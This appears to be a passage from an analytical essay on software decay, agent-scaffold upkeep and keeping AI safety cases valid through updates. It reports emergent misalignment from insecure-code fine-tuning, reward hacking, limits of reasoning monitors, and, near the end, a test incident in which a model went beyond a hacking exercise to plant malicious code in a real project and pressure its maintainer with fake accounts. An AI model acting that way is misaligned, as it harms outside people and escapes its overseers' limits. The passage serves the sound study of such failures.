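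Entanglement can produce stranger effects in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect largely disappeared when the same flawed code came with a request for insecure examples for a class. So the damage depended on what the examples implied about the writer's intentions, and a developer who checked only the model's coding ability would have missed it.

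The questions were chosen to bring out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. But developers have seen related problems when training their own models. Kaplan warns that a single badly designed reward can strengthen misaligned behaviour and teach a model to pursue high scores for their own sake. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty training environments. In written software, by contrast, a mistake in one of several thousand independent programs would usually affect only that program.

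The same spread can be helpful, because developers can't write an example for every situation and depend on a model applying what it learned from some examples to many others. Kaplan reports that models with stronger pretraining tend to generalise better from training in good behaviour. Removing entanglement completely would therefore also remove part of what makes learned systems useful.

### Updates that break what used to work

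An update regression is a case that the old version of a system handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Overall accuracy says little about how many there are. Suppose the old version gets 90% of cases right and the new one gets 92%. If r is the percentage of cases that regress and g the percentage that the update fixes, then

92 = 90 − r + g, so g = r + 2

When an update lowers a system's error rate from 10% to 8%, the share of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong can be anything from 0 to 8%. Out of 10,000 cases, the update might break none and fix 200, or break 800 and fix 1,000. A developer can tell these outcomes apart only by comparing the two versions case by case.

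*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found a regression in GPT-4 between March and June 2023. On the same programming problems, the share of answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. The code itself had not become worse, and a person could have ignored the marks, but software that ran the answers automatically would have stopped working.

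The result shows that a change can break a product without making the model less capable, but both models are long out of date, so it can't show how often current models regress. Written software has regressions too, but programmers can often tell from the code's structure which features a change might affect. With five independent surcharges in the parcel program, they know which 32 tests to repeat. A developer who retrains a model has no comparable list, so the cautious choice is to repeat all the tests.

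### What people can read from a network

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its results. If they succeeded completely, developers could predict the side effects of training and assessors could check a model's reasoning directly.

Neurons, the basic units of a network, may be easier to understand than researchers had thought when they assumed that each one mixes several unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if positive and negative signals count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) supports part of his view, finding that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

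Even if every neuron had a clear function, people would still need to know how the neurons work together, because well-understood parts can interact in unexpected ways, as they did in Leveson's chemical plant. Cammarata's estimate also leaves about a tenth of the neurons without one main function, and an assessor can't assume that these are unimportant.

Anthropic's interpretability team has become less ambitious about complete explanations. In a December 2026 update on its priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text have been more successful. Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. For now they can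 alert people to some problems, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a model is safe.

People can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models that monitor this reasoning will improve too, which is plausible, but they would have to improve fast enough.

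### Faults in the code around the model

A model needs ordinary software to run it, and this software closely follows the older patterns. Sculley and colleagues observed that in a mature system as little as 5% of the code might do machine learning, while the rest moves data around and connects the parts. Faults in that code can be hard to notice because the product's answers stay fluent and get only slightly worse.

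This happened to Anthropic in August and September 2025. Users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and some suspected the company of saving money. In a postmortem that Willison quotes, Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand and blamed three separate infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and caused a tendency to select lower-quality responses.

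The three bugs overlapped, so users reported different symptoms at different times. According to the postmortem, the routing bug at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how the system distributed work then raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug came from a compiler fault, and its effects varied with what ran before or after it and even with whether debugging tools were on.

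A rough calculation shows why the first bug was hard to detect. Suppose that a model normally completes 90% of test tasks but only 80% when a request goes to the wrong server, two figures invented for the example. To make a drop of size d twice as large as the typical sampling error, a tester needs about

n = 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 / d²

tasks. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average success rate falls by 0.08 percentage points, so the tester needs about 560,000 tasks. At 16%, the fall is 1.6 points and about 1,400 tasks are enough. A tester who knew which server had handled each request could find the problem with far fewer, but would first have to suspect the routing.

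Anthropic also serves Claude on three types of hardware, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports discussion of how difficult this is. Each type needs its own versions of some code, and all the versions have to produce equally good answers. In Brooks's terms this is accidental complexity, because it comes from the choice of chips, not the task of answering questions. The choice still made sense for a company that needed more computing power than one type of chip could supply.

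Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company did not discover until 12 September that one of the bugs also affected another model, Opus 3. It closed the incident five days later. None of the bugs had changed the models' parameters, so an assessor who tested those parameters on a correctly working server would have had accurate results for a system that some customers were not using. Anthropic said it would run more of its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which can catch this kind of fault if the tests are sensitive enough.

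## Do software and agent scaffolds decay as they are changed?

Parnas argued in *Software Aging* (1994) that programs age because their surroundings change and because people's edits make their design less clear. He accepted that software doesn't wear out as a machine does. A program that priced parcels correctly in 1994 would calculate the same prices today on the same computer.

A program can age even if nobody changes it. Parnas wrote that his first software product, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but that nobody would use it. In 1960 people were willing to hand in decks of cards and wait hours for results, but by 1994 they expected an immediate response.

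Parnas called the ageing that comes from edits "ignorant surgery". Suppose the designer of the parcel program meant each surcharge to depend only on the parcel, and a later programmer makes the insurance surcharge depend on the running total. Anyone who changes the program must then know both the original rule and the exception. Parnas wrote that after many such changes, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never understood it.

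At that point even repairs can do harm. Parnas reported that some early systems gained more than one new error, on average, for each error that programmers corrected. If each fix introduces r new faults, removing N faults takes

N + Nr + Nr² + … = N / (1 − r)

fixes. A program with 100 faults needs 200 fixes if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the work never ends, and the owner may do better to stop fixing bugs or abandon the program.

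### Lehman's laws and the growth of code

Meir Lehman began studying how programs change in a confidential 1969 study at IBM. The company largely ignored it, according to Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of the laws of software evolution*, but it started a new field of research. Lehman eventually proposed eight laws for software that people use in some real activity. Four of them bear on decay:

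- **Continuing change:** developers must keep adapting a program, or it becomes less satisfactory to use.
- **Increasing complexity:** as people change a program, it becomes more complex and harder to develop further, unless someone works to prevent this.
- **Continuing growth:** a program must keep gaining functions to satisfy its users.
- **Declining quality:** a program's quality seems to fall unless developers adapt it to changes in its surroundings.

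The word "unless" makes the law of increasing complexity hard to refute. If a program becomes simpler, a defender of the law can say that someone must have worked on simplifying it.

Growth is easier to test. Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), in *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, measured 404 million lines of code, most of it open source. The median project grew by 21% a year. At that rate, a project doubles in size in about 42 months, after which at least half of its lines are new.

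Hatton and colleagues estimate that median growth is between 20% and 22% a year. That range reflects only the uncertainty in the median, and individual projects varied much more. A quarter grew by less than 8% a year and another quarter by more than 46%. Growth of 30% is therefore quite ordinary, although Hatton and colleagues suggest that a plan requiring it for the next couple of years is unlikely to be realistic. The sample also can't show that all software grows, because they left out projects without a generally rising trend.

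A program may grow because it does more, so growth alone doesn't show decay. In one product that Hatton and colleagues describe, the warning sign was a fall in yearly growth from 25% to 6% over ten years, which happened because the key engineers were spending more and more of their time fixing problems. The company's founder responded by moving some of these engineers to new work and reviewing which old products to retire.

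### Does complexity keep rising?

Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested all eight laws on 705 releases of nine open-source projects. They confirmed only two of the laws, continuing change and continuing growth, in every project. They could not confirm a rise in defects, or in defects per line, in any project. The results for complexity depended on how they measured it.

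| Measure of complexity | Projects in which it rose |
|---|---|
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 9 of 9 |
| Total links between modules through shared data | 9 of 9 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, adjusted for number of modules | 3 of 9 |
| Links through shared data, adjusted for number of modules | 1 of 9 |
| Average number of calls per function | 2 of 9 |

The adjusted figures may make complexity look better controlled than it was. Neamtiu and colleagues divided each total by the number of possible pairs of modules, which grows with the square of the number of modules. A program with 50 modules, each linked to four others, has 100 links out of 1,225 possible ones, or 8%. If it grows to 100 modules that each still have four links, it has 200 links out of 4,950, or 4%. The measure has halved, but no module has become easier to understand.

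Neamtiu and colleagues also selected for long-lived, actively maintained projects, so a program that decayed until its developers gave up would not have qualified.

Israeli and Feitelson's *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* measured 810 versions of the kernel released between 1994 and 2008. The median cyclomatic complexity of a function fell from 4 to 2, and the share of functions above McCabe's suggested limit of 10 fell from 15% to about 8%. The average also fell, but mainly because developers added many small functions. If a program has 100 functions with an average score of 6 and gains 100 more with an average of 2, the overall average drops to 4 without anyone simplifying the original functions.

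Meanwhile, the number of functions scoring 50 or more rose from 15 to 400. Most of the extreme ones were in code for particular processors and devices, and any one computer uses only a small part of that code. Developers also seem able to work on such functions, since Jbara, Matan and Feitelson found in *High-MCC Functions in the Linux Kernel* that some had changed extensively over the years.

A redesign can greatly reduce a function's measured complexity. One function tested for a long list of possible requests, and its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the decisions in code, climbed to almost 600. In early 2000 the developers replaced the tests with a table that matched each request to the code for handling it, and the score dropped to 6. This change probably made the function much easier to extend, but the drop overstates the gain because cyclomatic complexity ignores entries in a table.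 The program could still have had just as many kinds of request to handle.

### Does old software become harder to change?

None of these measures shows directly whether programmers have to work harder. Eick, Graves and colleagues, in *Does Code Decay?* (2001), looked for more direct signs in telephone switching software with about 100 million lines and more than 15 years of change history. They defined code as decayed if it is "more difficult to change than it should be", judged by the cost, time and quality of changes. Code that is hard to change only because the task is hard doesn't count as decayed.

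Most of their analysis covered one part of the system, with about 2,500 files. They found three main signs of decay.

1. Changes spread further. The chance that a change would affect more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996.
2. Boundaries broke down. In 1988 the modules formed two clear groups, and programmers usually changed a module together with others in its own group. The groups had largely merged by the end of 1989, and by 1996 they were no longer visible.
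3. Changes led to faults. The modules with the most large, recent changes went on to have the most faults.

The model that best predicted faults added up a module's past changes:

expected faults ∝ sum of e^(−0.75 × age of change in years) × log(lines added and deleted)

In predicting a module's faults, a change counted for about half as much after a year. Adding the module's length or complexity did not improve the predictions, which suggests that long modules had more faults mainly because people changed them more. In another model, code that was a year older had about a third fewer faults than otherwise similar code. Old code that nobody changes may therefore be the most reliable part of a system, at least while its surroundings stay the same.

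The evidence for decay is weaker than the doubling in the first sign suggests. Even in 1996, nearly 95% of changes affected only one file. Eick and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the spread could reflect growth rather than decay.

A study of the same telephone software puts a figure on the extra work. Graves and Mockus (1998), in *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases*, combined time sheets with records of 2,794 changes by 11 experienced developers. Allowing for the developer and the type of change, they estimated that

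effort ∝ size^0.26 × 1.21^years

A similar change therefore took about 20% more effort each year. At that rate, effort would double in about four years. Doubling the size of a change added about as much effort as waiting a year (2^0.26 ≈ 1.2).

This is some of the best evidence for the progress argument's second premise, that each further piece of work takes more effort as software grows. In a program growing by 21% a year, an effort exponent of 1.2 would raise the effort per line by only about 4% a year. At that rate, the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI would offset about 14 years of decay. If changes instead become 20% harder each year, the same speedup would offset less than three years.

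However, the uncertainty range is 5% to 39% a year, and at 5% the same speedup would offset about 11 years of decay. The estimate also comes from a few developers working on one product in the 1990s. The model did not measure each task's inherent difficulty, so part of the increase may have come from more demanding features. An AI developer that replaces much of its code every year or two would not build up decay in the same way.

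### Decay and upkeep

Some pressure towards decay seems inevitable, since software in use has to change and usually grows. Feitelson (2011) notes in *Perpetual Development* that developers could in principle remove old features as fast as they add new ones, but Linux developers added far more than they removed. How much harder this growth makes the software to change depends partly on how well developers maintain it.

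Parnas recommended organising a program so that each likely change affects only a small part of it, writing down the reasons for design decisions, and having every design reviewed by someone responsible for the program's long-term future. He still thought ageing was inevitable, because designers can't foresee every change. The designers of the telephone system, for example, had assumed that phones stay in one place, and mobile phones broke that assumption.

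The evidence that upkeep works is encouraging but incomplete. Eick and colleagues found only suggestive signs that it slows decay. *Two Studies of Software Evolution* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) describes how Unix developers divided the system into modules to control its rising complexity, but says that this and other improvements in their coding practices seem to be slowing or even reversing. Neamtiu and colleagues say that programmers rarely set out to reduce complexity, and that it tends to fall as a by-product of large redesigns.

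Upkeep also takes time away from new features. Graves and Mockus estimated that restructuring and cleaning up code took 1.4 times as much effort as adding new functions of similar size. To see when upkeep increases total output, suppose one team spends a fifth of its time on it, which prevents all decay. A second team does no upkeep, and its changes become 20% harder each year. The table shows their total output, where 1 is what a team could produce in the first year if it did no upkeep.

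| After | With upkeep | Without upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 years | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 years | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The team that skips upkeep stays ahead for three years. If it expects to replace the program before then, letting the code decay is sensible. Many developers of agent scaffolds are in roughly this position, because new models can make their code obsolete within months.

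### When the model changes

A scaffold can stop working properly when its developer or another company replaces the model inside it. Futurum Group's *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* notes that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, removed settings that earlier models had accepted, including manual limits on how much the model thinks. The new model also used a different method to divide text into tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). A scaffold that relied on the removed settings would need editing, and one that cuts documents off at a fixed number of tokens might keep more or less of each document than before.

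A new model can also change which parts of a scaffold are worth having. Agents on long tasks eventually run out of room for their earlier work, so some scaffolds use compaction, which lets the model summarise that work and continue. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares three models using the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web.

| Model | Score |
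|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 43% |
| Opus 4.5 | 68% |
| Opus 4.6 | 84% |

Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. A developer testing that model could reasonably have decided that a larger budget was a waste of money, which would have been wrong for Opus 4.5. The newer models were probably also better at searching, so compaction does not explain the whole difference. But the comparison shows that a new model can make a test of a scaffold part out of date even if nobody edits the part.

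### When tools and websites change

Agents also depend on websites, other companies' software and the machines they run on. If a scaffold relies on 20 outside services, and each makes an incompatible change once every two years on average, its developers will have to repair about ten breakages a year, even if they never add a feature. Better models can reduce this work. A script that looks for a button labelled "Reserve" fails when the website renames it "Book now", but a model that reads the page may still click the right button.

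*The harness is the car* quotes Anthropic as saying that infrastructure configuration alone can change scores on agentic coding benchmarks by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between leading models. This result compares different setups rather than tracking one setup over time. But if a company changes its servers and its agent's score falls by three points, the developers could easily blame the model or the scaffold.

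Security patches are especially difficult changes to make, because systems stay vulnerable until they are patched, but a rushed patch can break them. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. The update was meant to help detect new attacks rather than repair a flaw, but patches face the same pressure for speed.

Installing more patches raises the chance of a fault, even if each patch is fairly safe. If each patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs five a month has a 45% chance of at least one outage in a year (1 − 0.99^60). If AI finds so many flaws that the organisation has to install 15 patches a month, the chance rises to 84%. Hurried testing would raise it further. Leaving the flaws open could still be worse, so this is a reason to make patches easier to test and reverse rather than to stop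 installing them.

### Workarounds that outlive their purpose

Developers often add code or instructions to make up for a model's weaknesses. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 would end long tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the company added resets that cleared the context. It later found that Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the resets were no longer useful.

Other workarounds limit the performance of better models. Scaffolds commonly pass every tool result back to the model in full, even if the model needs only one column of a large table. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first, the model's BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

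Instructions can become outdated in the same way. For its more advanced models, Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Earlier models often wrote incorrect code comments, so the old prompt included an instruction to write none by default. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

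The old instructions had also begun to contradict one another. Anthropic's staff found requests that contained both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and an instruction not to add comments. The instructions came from the system prompt, reusable guides called skills, and users, so nobody had written them as a consistent set. This is close to Parnas's ignorant surgery, although the damaged design is written in English instead of code.

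Some waste in a scaffold is not decay. Rentier Digital's *Agent Harness Engineering* describes a team whose agent rewrote a to-do list at every step, which accounted for about 30% of all the text the agent processed. The team found a method that used less text, and the article says the team's rewrites of the scaffold were not a response to new models.

### Are scaffolds cheap enough to rewrite?

Decay will do little to slow progress in capabilities if developers can easily rewrite a scaffold for each new model. Some effective scaffolds are small. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on a standard coding test, the best score at the time, with only a command line and a text editor as tools. Removing code is also usually less work than writing it. According to the blog post *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, Anthropic dropped a mechanism for dividing work into short stages because Opus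 4.6 could work coherently for more than two hours without it.

Developers can also design scaffolds to be replaceable. Anthropic moved the record of an agent's session outside the scaffold, so that if the scaffold crashes, a new copy can read the record and continue from the last event. This separation should also make it easier to switch to a new version of the scaffold.

Scaffolds also grow, however, and some additions help. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for saving notes raised its score on a related test from 60.4% to 67.2%. Commercial scaffolds can have hundreds of thousands of lines, and users add their own files. Anthropic has released a command that helps users trim these files, but users still have to check whether their agents work as well afterwards.

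Finding the unneeded parts of a scaffold can also take more work than deleting them. Suppose the system prompt and a tool description both tell the agent to test its code. Anthropic says that earlier models sometimes needed such repetition. Deleting either instruction alone may make no difference, but deleting both may stop the agent from testing. A developer with 20 instructions can try removing each one in 20 experiments, but checking every pair takes another 190.

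This reply is mostly right about capability. A developer that fails to update its scaffold can lose substantial performance, as the 16-point difference shows, but it has a strong incentive to look for such losses, and benchmarks can reveal many of them. Scaffold decay is therefore a recurring problem, but probably a small one compared with the gains from new models.

The reply is weaker for the parts of a scaffold that exist for safety. Anthropic recommends that scaffolds ask the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. Such a check will rarely raise a benchmark score and may lower it, so a developer who removes everything that doesn't improve performance could remove the check too. Some of Claude Code's early instructions were meant to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting a user's files. A benchmark could easily miss an increase in failures this rare, as with the coding agent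 that deleted customers' data.

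## Do safety cases stay valid when the AI system changes?

A safety case usually stays only partly valid when the AI system changes, because some of its evidence applies only to the old version. The developer has to work out which evidence still holds, and people in older industries have often done this late or badly.

### Marking the evidence in one safety case

Lee and colleagues wrote a small safety case for a pilot system that helps a government evaluate tenders, which are companies' bids for public contracts. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaces one of the two people who used to score each tender independently.

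- The claim is that a person and the AI together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people.
- The argument is a comparison. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so the new process is acceptable if it does no worse than the old one and its inconsistency stays below 5%.
- The main evidence is a trial on 200 synthetic tenders. The person and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, and two people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time.

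This evidence is a little weak even before anything changes, since 2.8% of 200 is only five or six tenders. If each tender counts as either consistent or inconsistent, a process with a true inconsistency rate of 5% would do this well by chance at least 6% of the time. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, so they may have used a finer measure.

Suppose the department also has three other pieces of evidence. Experts have approved a sample of the AI's written reasons. A test has shown that the AI's account cannot award a contract. In an exercise, human reviewers caught nine out of ten errors that testers had planted in the AI's scores. The department then either replaces GPT-4o with a newer model, lets the AI search the web for information about bidders, or starts using the unchanged system for construction contracts.

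| Evidence | New model | Web search | Construction contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI inconsistent 2.8% of the time | fails | fails | fails |
| Two people inconsistent 3.0% of the time | holds | holds | fails |
| Experts approved the AI's reasons | fails | fails | fails |
| AI's account cannot award a contract | holds | needs a recheck | holds |
| Reviewers caught 90% of planted errors | in doubt | in doubt | fails |

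"Fails" means the evidence no longer supports the claim. The claim may still be true, and a newer model may well be better at the job.

When the model changes, the figure for two people still holds because the people are the same. The result from the planted errors may not hold, because a newer model may make fewer mistakes but explain them more convincingly, so reviewers might catch a smaller share.

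Adding web search doesn't change the model's parameters, but none of the test tenders came with web pages, and a bidder can now publish text designed to sway the AI. The permission test needs to be repeated because a tool that opens web pages may also be able to submit forms.

The move to construction contracts weakens the safety case the most, although the model and scaffold stay the same. Even the human baseline becomes unreliable, because two people may disagree more about a bridge contract than about an office furniture contract.

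Evidence about permissions is the most likely to stay valid after a change because it concerns a limit set in ordinary software. Evidence about the model's behavior is the least likely to stay valid. This fits the narrower version of the assurance argument's first premise, that a change invalidates only some claims.

### The chance that all the evidence survives

Suppose a safety case rests on 20 pieces of evidence and an update invalidates each one with probability 5%. If these events are independent, the chance that all 20 survive is

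0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The case therefore needs repair after almost two out of three updates. After four updates without repair, it has less than a 2% chance of still being intact. For the case to have a 90% chance of staying intact through a single update, each piece of evidence would need a failure probability of about 0.5%.

The repair may be small, because an update invalidates one piece of evidence on average, and only 8% of updates invalidate three or more. But the developer doesn't know which evidence is invalid, and may have to recheck all 20 pieces to find out.

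Pieces of evidence often fail for a shared reason. If ten results come from the same model, retraining that model puts all ten in doubt. In every row of the table, an update invalidates each piece of evidence with an average probability of 5%, but the rows differ in how the failures cluster. In the middle row, one update in ten is large and invalidates each piece with probability 41%. For the other updates, the probability is 1%.

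| How evidence fails | Chance that all 20 survive | Average number lost when any fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36% | 1.6 |
| Mostly in large updates | 74% | 3.8 |
| All together | 95% | 20 |

Shared causes make it more likely that the whole case survives, but they make the failures much worse.

They also weaken backup evidence. Suppose the 20 pieces form ten pairs, each supporting a different claim, and either piece is enough to support its claim. If failures are independent, both pieces in a pair fail with probability 0.25%, and all ten claims survive an update 97.5% of the time. If the two pieces in each pair always fail together, all ten claims survive only 60% of the time. Two tests of the same model may therefore give a claim much less protection than two independent tests would.

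Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI safety cases, so 5% is only an illustration. Retraining a model is probably closer to the middle and bottom rows, while small edits to a modular scaffold should be closer to the top row.

### What older industries learned about upkeep

A safety case can go out of date even if the system stays the same. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid list three things that can challenge a safety case during a system's life: new regulations, new safety evidence and changes to the design. They found that many safety engineers struggled to maintain safety cases, mainly because the engineers had no systematic way to trace how a change affects the argument. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) add changes in how people operate the system and in its surroundings,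 and warn that the effects of a change may not be obvious.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows how easily engineers can miss such an effect. Its guidance software included code from the older Ariane 4 that stored a value related to horizontal speed as a 16-bit number, which could not exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's flight path had always kept the value within that limit, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster. The number overflowed, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Years of successful flights were good evidence that the code worked on Ariane 4, but they did not show that it would work on a rocket with a different flight path.

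Some methods automatically trace a change through a safety case's argument. If a test result supports a claim, and that claim supports a broader one, the software marks both claims when someone changes the part of the system that the test covered. fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance* distinguishes what a change might affect from what it does affect, which someone still has to determine. The literature review *Safety Case Maintenance* found that existing methods mark more elements as affected than are, and that companies still do the work by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes.

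Marking too much evidence for rechecking is safer than marking too little, but it wastes engineers' time. If a method marks 12 pieces of evidence when only two have failed, engineers do six times as much rechecking as they need to. After several false alarms, they may start to approve the marked items without looking closely.

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is the best-known example of one that missed a hazard left by old modifications. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot-air pipe.

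The pipe was part of the original design. A cooling system that engineers added later kept it hot during flight. Refuelling equipment, first fitted in a hurry for the Falklands War in 1982, created a new way for fuel to escape near the pipe. Each modification had a sensible purpose, but the combination of a hot pipe and escaping fuel was deadly.

BAE Systems, which made the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that the fire hazard was among these. People on the project had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, although it had carried no refuelling equipment for some of that time. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

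The Nimrod example shows that a safety case gives little protection if the people writing it already believe the system is safe, not that safety cases are useless for systems that change. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating months without a serious incident as proof that a product is safe, even though the model and its tools changed several times in those months.

### Approving changes in advance

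Medical regulators have a way to avoid a full review of every update. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a device together with a plan for changing it, called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI asks for three things in the plan:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
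2. the methods it will use to develop, test and release them, including the results a new version must achieve;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The company's plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 90% of cases in a test set that the developers never train on. The company could then release that version without a new application. If the new version found only 88%, or if the company wanted the software to look for tuberculosis too, the plan would not cover the release.

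The regulator considers the difficult questions once, before the company has a commercial reason to argue that a particular update is harmless. The company knows in advance which evidence it must replace and what standard the new evidence must meet.

A company can pass a fixed test by luck if it tries often enough. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the company tests ten of them with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A plan therefore needs fresh test data or a limit on attempts.

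The method suits products with a narrow purpose and a clear measure of success. For a general AI agent, nobody can list all the uses in advance, and an update meant to improve coding may change how the agent handles email. Developers could still use the method for parts of an agent. For example, a plan might permit new tools that only read data but require a full review of any tool that can spend money or delete files.

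### Safety cases tied to live measurements

Cârlan and colleagues proposed a more automated approach in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). They would link each claim to the current state of the AI system, so that software can detect when the two no longer agree. They rely on safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits set beforehand. If an indicator crosses its limit, the software alerts people to revise the claims that depend on it.

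In the tender example, the department could track how often the person and the AI disagree in the latest 200 tenders, and reopen the safety case if the rate goes above 5%. For a claim that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, the indicator might be the model's score on a set of hacking tests. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a safety case for this kind of claim.

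Lee and colleagues turned the idea into a reusable pattern in January 2026. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this claim, a developer shows that it followed a set procedure for changes, that the new version did not do significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the live indicators stayed within their limits. The developer also includes records of who approved the release.

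The comparison between versions can easily miss a decline in performance. If an update doubled the tender system's inconsistency from 2.8% to 5.6%, a trial of 200 tenders for each version would show no statistically significant difference about seven times in ten. Small increases can also add up. If the department accepts an increase of half a percentage point at each update, inconsistency could reach 7.8% after ten updates without any single comparison looking alarming. Comparing each new version with the original as well as the previous one would catch this gradual rise.

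An indicator can improve as a system becomes less safe. If human reviewers get into the habit of accepting the AI's scores, they will disagree with it less often, and the department will see inconsistency fall while it loses its main protection against the AI's mistakes. Indicators also usually give no warning of rare disasters, for the same reason that short tests reveal little about them.

Lee and colleagues admit several limits. Live data can arrive faster than people can assess it, and automatically revising an argument when an AI's behaviour changes takes a lot of computation. The field also lacks common standards, shared tools and trusted data sources. They point out that safety cases rely heavily on tests by "red teams", people who try to make a system misbehave, and that others often can't reproduce these tests because the methods vary widely.

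Their tender example also doesn't test whether a safety case can keep up with repeated updates to the system, because it compares only one version with human reviewers. Language models could help draft the revisions, but Lee and colleagues found that the models still struggle with accuracy and with tracing claims to evidence unless people check their output.

### The same test with newer models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests AI models, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Its tests in 2026 show why that context needs to include the exact model version.

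In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the tests ran with open internet access and some safety filters off. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

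An outdated assumption influenced the test's design. AISI told Cyber Daily that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions against such behaviour. The exercise was also faulty and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more extreme methods.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how common the behaviour was by putting eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like the one in July. Each model had to solve a hacking challenge with a defined target. The researchers recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the reasons it gave for not doing so.

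| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or not allowed |

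Old results would have misled an assessor in both directions. In these scenarios, an assessor would have badly underestimated the danger of GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.5's score and thought Mythos 5.1 far more dangerous than it was from Mythos 5's. Lee and colleagues give an example of a safety argument in which a new model counts as safe because people used its predecessors safely for over a year and it matches or beats their safety scores. The OpenAI results show how important the second condition is, and that developers have to include the right test when they compare scores.

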